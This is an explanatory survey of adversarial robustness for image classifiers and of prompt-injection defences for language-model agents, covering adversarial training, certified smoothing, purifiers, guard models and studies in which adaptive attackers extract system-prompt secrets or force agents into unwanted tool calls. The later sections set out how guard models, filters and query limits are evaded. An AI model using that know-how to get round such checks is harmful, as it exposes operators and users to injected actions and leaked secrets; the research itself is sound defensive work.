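Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss on labelled images low. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

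min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(F(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with correct labels y, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all changes of up to 8/255 per value. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the developer solves the outer minimisation. If the developer could get the whole expression close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation would fool the network.

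Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10, whose small photographs belong to ten classes. With those settings, one training step goes like this:

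1. The software picks 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images and adds a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and takes ten PGD steps of two grey levels each, resetting any value that has moved more than eight levels from the original.
3. It computes the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss, then discards the perturbations, because the new weights will have different weak spots.

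*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the weight update in step 4 as

θ ← θ − η · (1/N) · Σ ∇L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where N is the number of images, η sets the size of the step and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. Apart from the δᵢ, this is the update used in ordinary training.

The two-class linear model from the earlier worked example shows how the update changes a classifier. An attack of eight grey levels lowered its score from 3 to −1.72, which raises the loss from 0.05 to 1.88. Training on the attacked image changes each weight by

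η · 0.85 · (xᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ))

where 0.85 is the probability the model now gives the wrong label. On the unaltered image, the factor would be 0.05 and there would be no ε term. The attacked image therefore has about 18 times as much influence, and the ε term pulls every weight towards zero. A weight keeps its size only if its pixel differs between the two classes by more than the attacker can cancel. This fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learn fragile patterns because ordinary training rewards them.

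According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training step needs about nine times as much computation with the ten-step attack. A single-step attack needs less, but *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* notes that networks trained against the fast gradient sign method alone did not withstand PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, probably because the boundary between classes has to be more complicated.

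### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A tester also has to approximate the inner maximum, so a high robust accuracy may only mean that the attack was weak. Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of PGD with different losses, FAB looks for a small perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack works without gradients. None has settings to tune, so the tester can't weaken the test through a careless or hopeful choice.

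An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images, and 30 images fall in both sets. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the model on 50 images, which lowers it to 50%. Some classifiers also resist one attack almost completely but are vulnerable to another.

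RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The paper that introduced it, *RobustBench*, cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on nearly all the original evaluations of published defences. The leaderboard lists four defences for CIFAR-10 that classify 89% to 94% of ordinary images correctly but less than 2% of attacked ones. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% on unattacked images and 0% on attacked ones.

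AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, because its attacks aren't designed for any particular defence. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values. It appeared to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack that replaced this step with a smoother one when computing gradients lowered the figure to 73.10%. Robust accuracy for another defence, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the tester added perturbations optimised on a related model.

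The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. The accompanying paper, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, argues that a standard test can be accurate without an attack adapted to each model, if the benchmark restricts the kinds of model it accepts.

### The leading models

The table lists the leaders on RobustBench and two results that were not on its leaderboards in April 2026. Wu, Song and colleagues (not the team that attacked agents on VisualWebArena) reported those two results in 2025 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes instead of 10.

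| Images and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, from 2023 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
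| ImageNet, 4/255 | RobustBench's highest AutoAttack score, with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The 62.12% figure may be slightly too high, because adaptive attacks lowered MeanSparse's scores on the other two image sets by two to three points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% on ImageNet at the same budget, using 5,000 test images. All three image sets therefore have a published result higher than the leaderboard's. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the list is no longer a reliable guide to the best results.

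The most important measure for an attacker is the share of a model's correct answers that the attack can change. AutoAttack changes 21% of the leaderboard model's correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 43% on CIFAR-100. The newer transformers have higher robust accuracy, but AutoAttack changes a slightly larger share of their correct answers, 22% and 47%, because much of their improvement is on clean images. An attacker who can choose among several pictures would soon find one that works.

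### What data and computing power have bought

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44.04% for the network by Mądry and colleagues to about 75%. Much of the gain comes from using more training images. RobustBench lists a 2019 model at 59.53% that used extra unlabelled images, a 2023 model at 70.69% that used 50 million synthetic images, and the 2024 leader at 73.71%, which used 300 million.

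Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic images by training the same transformer on different mixtures of training images. They evaluated robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack, which is a little weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
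| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Synthetic images raised both accuracies by about 17 points. Transformers may benefit more than most models because they tend to memorise small training sets. Longer training helped less. Training a larger transformer for five times as long raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.17% to 74.97%.

To estimate how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

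loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. Poorer synthetic images raise both B and E, so a larger quantity of bad images can't fully make up for their quality.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The study's best model took a little over 10²¹, so closing the remaining gap of about 16 points would require almost a billion times as much computation. This extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude and could easily be wrong. It also assumes the same training method and type of network, so it isn't contradicted by the newer transformers,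 which scored about one point higher than the study's best model.

Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set, because the perturbation had changed what roughly one image in ten seemed to show. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture labelled "horse" showed a horse. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and attacks on a robust network tend to produce changes that also affect what people see. A model that matched human judgement would therefore still appear to fail on about a tenth of this test.

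Recent gains have been larger on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on about a billion images and beat the previous record by 11.4 points. To reduce the computation needed, they first trained against a one-step attack on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, then briefly against a three-step attack on full-size images. In a test with a smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation by three-quarters but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2 points. Without the short second stage, the smaller network's robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

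### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary models. The difference from the best ordinary model measures how much accuracy a company gives up by choosing a robust model, while the difference from an ordinary model with the same architecture is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost through the training itself. The table gives the average differences. The last column includes only models for which Bunzel found a figure for exactly the same architecture.

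| Images and budget | Robust models | Compared with the best ordinary model | Compared with the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 points | −7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 points | −4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 points | −14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 points | −8.5 points (30 models) |

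These figures may understate how much accuracy robust training loses. Many of the robust CIFAR models were trained on millions of extra images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, and the ImageNet comparison used ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, although better versions exist. The figures may also overstate the loss, because the averages include many old models. The CIFAR-10 transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues scores 3.7 points below the best ordinary model and about one point above the ordinary network on RobustBench.

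Developers can adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training. Its loss adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty, weighted by β, for how much the attack changes the model's output. Raising β usually lowers clean accuracy and increases robustness. But when Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%. Some of the loss in clean accuracy may therefore come from poorly chosen settings.

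Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists such a combination, MixedNUTS, with 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than that of the leaderboard's top model, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues, who argue on theoretical grounds that some trade-off is unavoidable. That may be true, but the size of the trade-off in current models depends heavily on how developers build them.

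### Guarantees from random noise

A network that survives AutoAttack might still fail against a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used random noise to rule this out for perturbations up to a certain length. Their method turns any classifier F into a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, applies F to many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Suppose F gives the most common label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

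R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can then change the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p.

Take σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof shows that the easiest classifier to attack, among all those with these probabilities, has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. A perturbation of length d moves the cloud of noisy copies d/σ standard deviations towards that boundary, so the original label keeps a share of Φ(1.28 − d/0.5) of the copies. The share is 61% at a length of 0.5 and falls to 50%, a tie, at 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without more information about F.

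Earlier experiments showed that stability under noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack. This is true of F, which may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation. The guarantee covers only the vote over noisy copies of the input. It holds because a small shift in the input leaves most of those copies at points the noise could also have produced from the original.

Perturbation budgets for images usually limit the change to each value, so a certified Euclidean radius has to be converted. If every value changes by the same amount, the Euclidean length is that amount times the square root of the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.64 allows 0.64/√3,072 of the full range, or 2.9 grey levels per value. Stored images use whole levels, so the guarantee covers changing every value by two levels but not by three. For an image with 150,528 values, the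 same radius allows only 0.42 grey levels per value, so changing every value by one level would exceed it, although the guarantee would cover a change of 163 levels to a single value.

This comparison slightly disadvantages large images because it keeps σ fixed. Cohen and colleagues point out that a picture with more pixels stays recognisable under stronger noise, since averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of it. To give the larger image the same guarantee per value, σ would have to rise sevenfold, to 3.5, without lowering p₁. Their ImageNet results fall far short of this. The table gives approximate certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius.

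| Radius | Equal change to every value | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 grey levels | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 grey levels | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 grey levels | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 grey levels | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Smoothing also requires many runs of the network for each answer, because nobody can calculate p₁ exactly. Even if all the copies get the same label, a finite sample can't prove p₁ is 1. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a radius of about 1.2, and 100,000 copies raise it only to about 1.9.

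An agent would have to repeat its model call this many times at every step and vote on the resulting tool calls. The noise would also make small text on a screenshot illegible, since σ = 0.5 corresponds to 127 grey levels. Noise of at most 16 levels made web agents fail about two-fifths of their tasks, although their models, unlike the usual base network in smoothing, had not been trained to handle noise.

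Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an equal distance in all directions. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes, but researchers have also proved negative results about smoothing. Other methods can certify robustness without smoothing when the attacker has a limit on the change to each input value. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with a proven accuracy of 32.24% against changes of up to 8/255 per value. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so the proof understates its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

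### Image encoders that feed language models

Many VLMs use an image encoder from the CLIP family. If a small perturbation to an image couldn't change the encoder's output much, the language model would receive nearly the same input as from the original image, and the attacker would have less influence over its response.

Wang, Li and colleagues adapted adversarial training to image encoders trained on captioned pictures. Most pictures on the web have captions but no class labels, so they used CLIP's text encoder, which stayed fixed, to represent each caption. In training, an inner attack perturbs each picture so that its representation matches its caption as poorly as possible compared with the other captions in the batch. An outer step then adjusts the image encoder to restore the match. The resulting model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

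In the team's tests on a smaller network, strengthening the training attacks by raising the number of steps in the final stage from one to three increased robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%. These results are for classification. A VLM's encoder must also preserve text, positions and other details that a class label leaves out, so a two-point loss in classification could correspond to a larger or smaller loss in an agent's performance.

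Qian and Kang's defence for shopping agents provides more direct evidence about agents. It cut attack success to below 10%, but it combined robust encoders with a check of the agent's choice, so the figure doesn't show how well the encoders would protect an agent alone. A robust encoder could also help when several products fit the request equally well, a case in which such a check can't help.

### Whether small budgets are the right test

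Many real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within four or eight grey levels. Criminals cropped and masked pictures to get past a phishing detector, malware authors can add megabytes to a file, and the picture in the Gemini CLI attack contained hidden text that the model read correctly. A network with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 could fail against all of these. Some optimised pictures also exceed the usual limits, including the product pictures at 16/255 and the wallpaper at up to 25/255.

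Defenders of small perturbation budgets can reply that a model should at least withstand changes that leave a picture's meaning intact. Mądry and colleagues describe robustness against well-defined attacks as a "stepping stone" and call for better measures of visual similarity. RobustBench adds that robust models have proved useful for other purposes, such as transfer to new tasks and resistance to unfamiliar perturbations. The ImageNet model by Wang, Li and colleagues supports the claim about unfamiliar perturbations. It was trained only against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value, but it beat the best earlier models of that kind by about 14 points against attacks with a limit on Euclidean length and by about 13 points against attacks with a limit on the sum of the changes. That evidence applies to other small pixel changes, but not to hidden text or added file content.

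The reply is convincing where an attacker can choose pixel values. Changes of up to four grey levels made open VLMs wrongly report that an object was missing from a photograph at least 98.9% of the time, and changes of eight levels were enough to influence shopping agents. A VLM that fails at four levels is unsafe with pictures from strangers, whatever else attackers might try. The reply doesn't extend to malware detectors, because limiting how much each byte's value can change makes little sense for programs.

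The limit is also a poor stand-in for meaning within image classification. On CIFAR-10, changes of eight grey levels made about a tenth of the attacked images stop matching their labels, so the test is too strict because it still counts those labels as correct. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that keep only valid images. For an agent, the size of the altered area also matters. Suppose a model receives a screenshot as 224 by 224 pixels, and a seller's picture fills 5% of it. If the seller changes every value in that picture by 16 grey levels, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 5.4, nearly twice the largest radius in the ImageNet table, although 95% of the screenshot is untouched.

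## Input filters and guard models under adaptive attack

Robust training requires changing a model's weights, which a company that builds an agent on a closed model usually can't do. It can instead alter each input before the model receives it, reject inputs that look tampered with, or have a guard model check incoming text for planted instructions. Such defences often score very well in their developers' own tests but much worse against an attacker who knows about them.

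### Cleaning the input

An input filter replaces the classifier F(x) with F(g(x)), where g should leave an ordinary picture nearly unchanged but disrupt a perturbation. Simple filters crop or resize the picture, compress it as a JPEG or round its brightness values. Purifiers use a generative model to rebuild the picture so that it more closely resembles the model's training images. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), the standard purifier for images is DiffPure, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images from noise. The added noise should mask the perturbation, and denoising should restore a natural picture.

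*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purified inputs respond to small changes. It found that purifiers mostly smooth the attack's perturbation or push it in a consistent direction, and rarely restore the response to the clean image.

### Hidden gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed without proof to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they spoiled the gradient attackers use to find adversarial examples but did not remove the examples themselves.

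A defence can spoil the gradient by making the input jump between fixed values. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, turns each brightness value into a row of bits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero, as if the pixel didn't matter, but raising it just past 0.7 flips a bit. Randomness also interferes, because a step computed for one random resizing of the picture may not help with the next. If a purifier runs a network many times in a row, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as it passes back through those runs.

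Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that obtain a usable gradient in each of these cases while staying within the perturbation limits that each defence's developers had set. The table covers four of the seven.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Strongest of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
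| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The attacks in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" completely defeated six of seven defences. The seventh, Defense-GAN, a purifier tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. One of the six defeated defences was a detector that measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. It missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker had prepared them without knowing the detector existed.

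The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training. The network by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had appeared to keep 80%, but it fell to 30% under the new attack. The combination was weaker than adversarial training alone because its developers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding hampered.

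In the original evaluation of that combination, adversarial examples transferred from another network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs of hidden gradients. The others are that one large step works better than many small ones, that random guessing finds adversarial examples the gradient missed, that a larger budget doesn't help the attacker, and that even an unlimited budget doesn't bring complete success. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat their absence as proof that a defence doesn't hide gradients, although some defences do so without showing these signs.

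The 2018 study also set out an evaluation rule under which the developer fixes every detail of the defence before an adaptive attack begins. The attacker is bound only by the stated limits on access and perturbation size. As with AutoAttack, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tried. If the developer later changes the defence, the attacker may attack again.

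### Purifiers under stronger tests

DiffPure's reported accuracy has fallen as researchers have applied this rule more thoroughly. Its developers reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A later evaluation found 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) found 45.83% on 512 test images by calculating the gradient more carefully. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported a similar fall, from 70.64% to 46.88%, at a budget of 8/255. DiffPure had appeared more robust than adversarial training, but its measured accuracy is now about the same as that of the adversarially trained network of 2017.

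*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under an attack built for them. The attack limits how different the picture looks rather than how far each pixel value may move, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 45.83%. The study's own purifier did better, but its developers ran the test.

Simple filters on agents' screenshots, such as the JPEG compression tried against WebMirage, protect agents much less when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested attacks on the page images that agents read. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise, when the attacker knew about the filter. The test used 60 pages, so each figure is uncertain by several points or more, but the falls are too large to be due to chance.

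*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* found no published adaptive attack that had broken either of the two main text purifiers. Given how image purifiers have fared under such attacks, this probably reflects a lack of testing more than real robustness.

### Guard models

A guard model reads a web page, email or tool result before the main model does, or reads the main model's output afterwards, and scores how much the text resembles an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text. Most guard models are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. They are therefore two-label classifiers, like malware detectors, and an attacker can try to evade them in the same way.

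A guard model's flagging threshold matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent reads more texts per task. If a guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, its errors are independent, and an agent reads 50 texts per task, the guard interrupts 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of harmless tasks. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% reduces this to about 5%, but it also lets more attacks through.

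Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the rule of 2018 to twelve defences for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences were of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the text around the input. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised to prevent harmful answers.
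- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the main model to resist examples of attacks.
- Guard models screen text separately. The study tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, and treats failure as a sign of attack. MELON runs the agent again without the user's real request and flags any tool call that appears in both runs.

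The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defences. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work from four types: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and human attackers. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded in 96% of cases. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, both of which are meant to stop users from extracting harmful content. They also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Data Sentinel.

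The team tested the other seven on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent with tools such as email and a calendar encounters planted instructions. The search could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario. In each table cell, the first figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the second is for GPT-5 Mini. The median query count includes only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

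| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% / 72% | 30% / 0% | 100% / 75% | 13 / 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% / 76% | 28% / 0% | 99% / 47% | 14 / 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% / 75% | 21% / 0% | 95% / 69% | 14 / 38 |
| Protect AI | 39% / 42% | 15% / 0% | 90% / 81% | 30 / 81 |
| PIGuard | 39% / 54% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 49% | 46 / 82 |
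| PromptGuard | 72% / 77% | 26% / 0% | 94% / 75% | 21 / 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% / 61% | 28% / 0% | 90% / 56% | 22 / 76 |
| MELON | 58% / 66% | 0% / 0% | 89% / 71% | 20 / 110 |

With no defence in place, the fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who tested any of these products on that model with only the fixed attack would have seen every attempt fail and could have wrongly credited the product.

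PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. PromptGuard hardly affected ordinary work but did little to stop the search. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the stricter guards would still provide their modest protection if operators tuned them to an acceptable false-alarm rate. The search also received each guard model's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker may not have.

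As a group, people did better than the search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, without being told which defences they faced. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the participants, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

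### Nine configurations and three secrets

In another test, a guard model failed early and the only defence that held was ordinary program code. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, in a chatbot's system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. An attacking program posed as the user and tried to extract the secrets. Both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round, scored the replies and used the best attempts to write the next ten. It sent more than 20,000 messages across nine configurations.

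A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, plus smaller amounts for the bot's name and for phrases copied from the prompt. For each defence, the table gives the first round in which a reply scored at least 0.9, the score for all three secrets.

| Defence | Round of the critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | by round 9 |
| Input screening by fixed patterns and a guard model | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
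| Tags marking user input as data | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above user input | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output check in application code | none in 500 |
| All of the above defences combined | none in 500 |

The ninth configuration combined every layer except the output check. In 5,000 attacks it leaked 23 times, but the worst leak scored 0.10, so no secret got out. Combining layers can apparently limit the damage even when each layer fails on its own.

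The output check blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. Persuasive wording has no effect on it because it only compares strings. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. The scoring also counted only exact matches, which the check already blocked, so a score of zero was close to guaranteed. They acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would have escaped both the check and the scoring.

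The experiment measured leaked secrets, not tool calls. Software can search for a secret it has been given in advance, but it has no list of every harmful email or purchase. Application code can still check a call's recipient or amount against the user's permissions, but the experiment did not test that kind of check. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

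After 25 rounds, the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt had leaked in 0.4% of attempts, with a worst score of 0.05. It then broke almost completely in round 277. Scores stayed near zero for long periods and then jumped in a single round, so a short test gave little hint of later leaks.

### Attackers that work in teams

The newest of these studies measures tool calls directly. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built 100 scenarios from 249 invented tools. In each, an agent works on a user's request and receives a tool result in which the attacker can plant text. The attacker's goal is one particular call to an unrelated tool, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the user is booking a tutor. Success requires the right tool, every argument, exact numbers and nearly exact text. (Kurakin also led the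 2016 experiments with printed pictures. The new study comes from Google DeepMind.)

The attacker consists of sixteen AI agents in eight teams. They share notes and can see one another's best attempts. Each agent may test 20 candidates, for a budget of 320 queries per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model.

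| Target model | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The result depends heavily on the attacker. When the attacking agents ran on any of the three Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 queries in all 100 scenarios, so a tester using one of these older attackers would have found no weakness. Kurakin and colleagues also report that attacks people wrote for a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That might have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

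The team obtained these figures with the separate filters that Google runs around Gemini switched off, and chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't resist merely by recognising a dangerous request. Thefts from a real product could therefore succeed much less often. In one small comparison with the filters on, the team used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. An existing open-source attack succeeded in 2. The scenarios, attacker and budget all differed from those in the main test, so the low numbers can't be attributed to the filters alone.

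### What a query budget means for an operator

Even a very good filter eventually fails if the attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adaptive attackers should do better than this, since they learn from their failures.

A limit on attempts helps most when the model is already robust. The attackers broke 13 of Gemini 4 Argon's 100 scenarios in the first 150 queries and another 21 in the remaining 170, so a limit of 150 would have prevented 21 of the 34 successes. The same limit would have prevented only 2 of the 99 successes against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Successes against Gemini 4 Argon showed no sign of levelling off, so more queries would probably have reduced the share of unbroken scenarios below 66%.

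The query limit would have to apply to the account the attacker practises on, which need not be the victim's. Someone who plants text in a web page can sign up for the same product, refine the text and publish it when it works, so the victim's agent may see it only once. The operator therefore has to look for the practice queries, which may be spread over many accounts. At 20 queries per account, an attacker needs only 16 accounts to make the full 320 queries. If the product runs on an open model, the attacker can do much of the practice on their own computer, where the operator can't count the queries.

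Attackers can also use what they learn from one target against the next. In one test, Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker record each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 queries in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the attacker started with no recorded strategies and kept none. A query limit for each target doesn't account for what the attacker learned from other targets.

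Monitoring can use failed attempts to detect an attacker's search. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, attacks on most defences failed for dozens of rounds before anything serious leaked. An alarm that counted repeated, similar attempts could have sounded much earlier than one that waited for leaks to get gradually worse, which would have come too late. Neither study tested an alarm that counted attempts.

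Operators can also limit what attackers learn from a system's responses. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself, hiding the target's written reasoning raised the target's resistance at 150 queries from 61% to 73%. Withholding a guard model's confidence score may have a similar effect.

### Whether higher costs are enough

The available figures support the argument that filters make attacks take more effort even when they fail to stop them, but the increase is often small. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PromptGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 21, and PIGuard to 46. These medians leave out the scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate the extra effort. In the test with three secrets, the defences that eventually failed held for roughly four to thirty times as many rounds as no defence.

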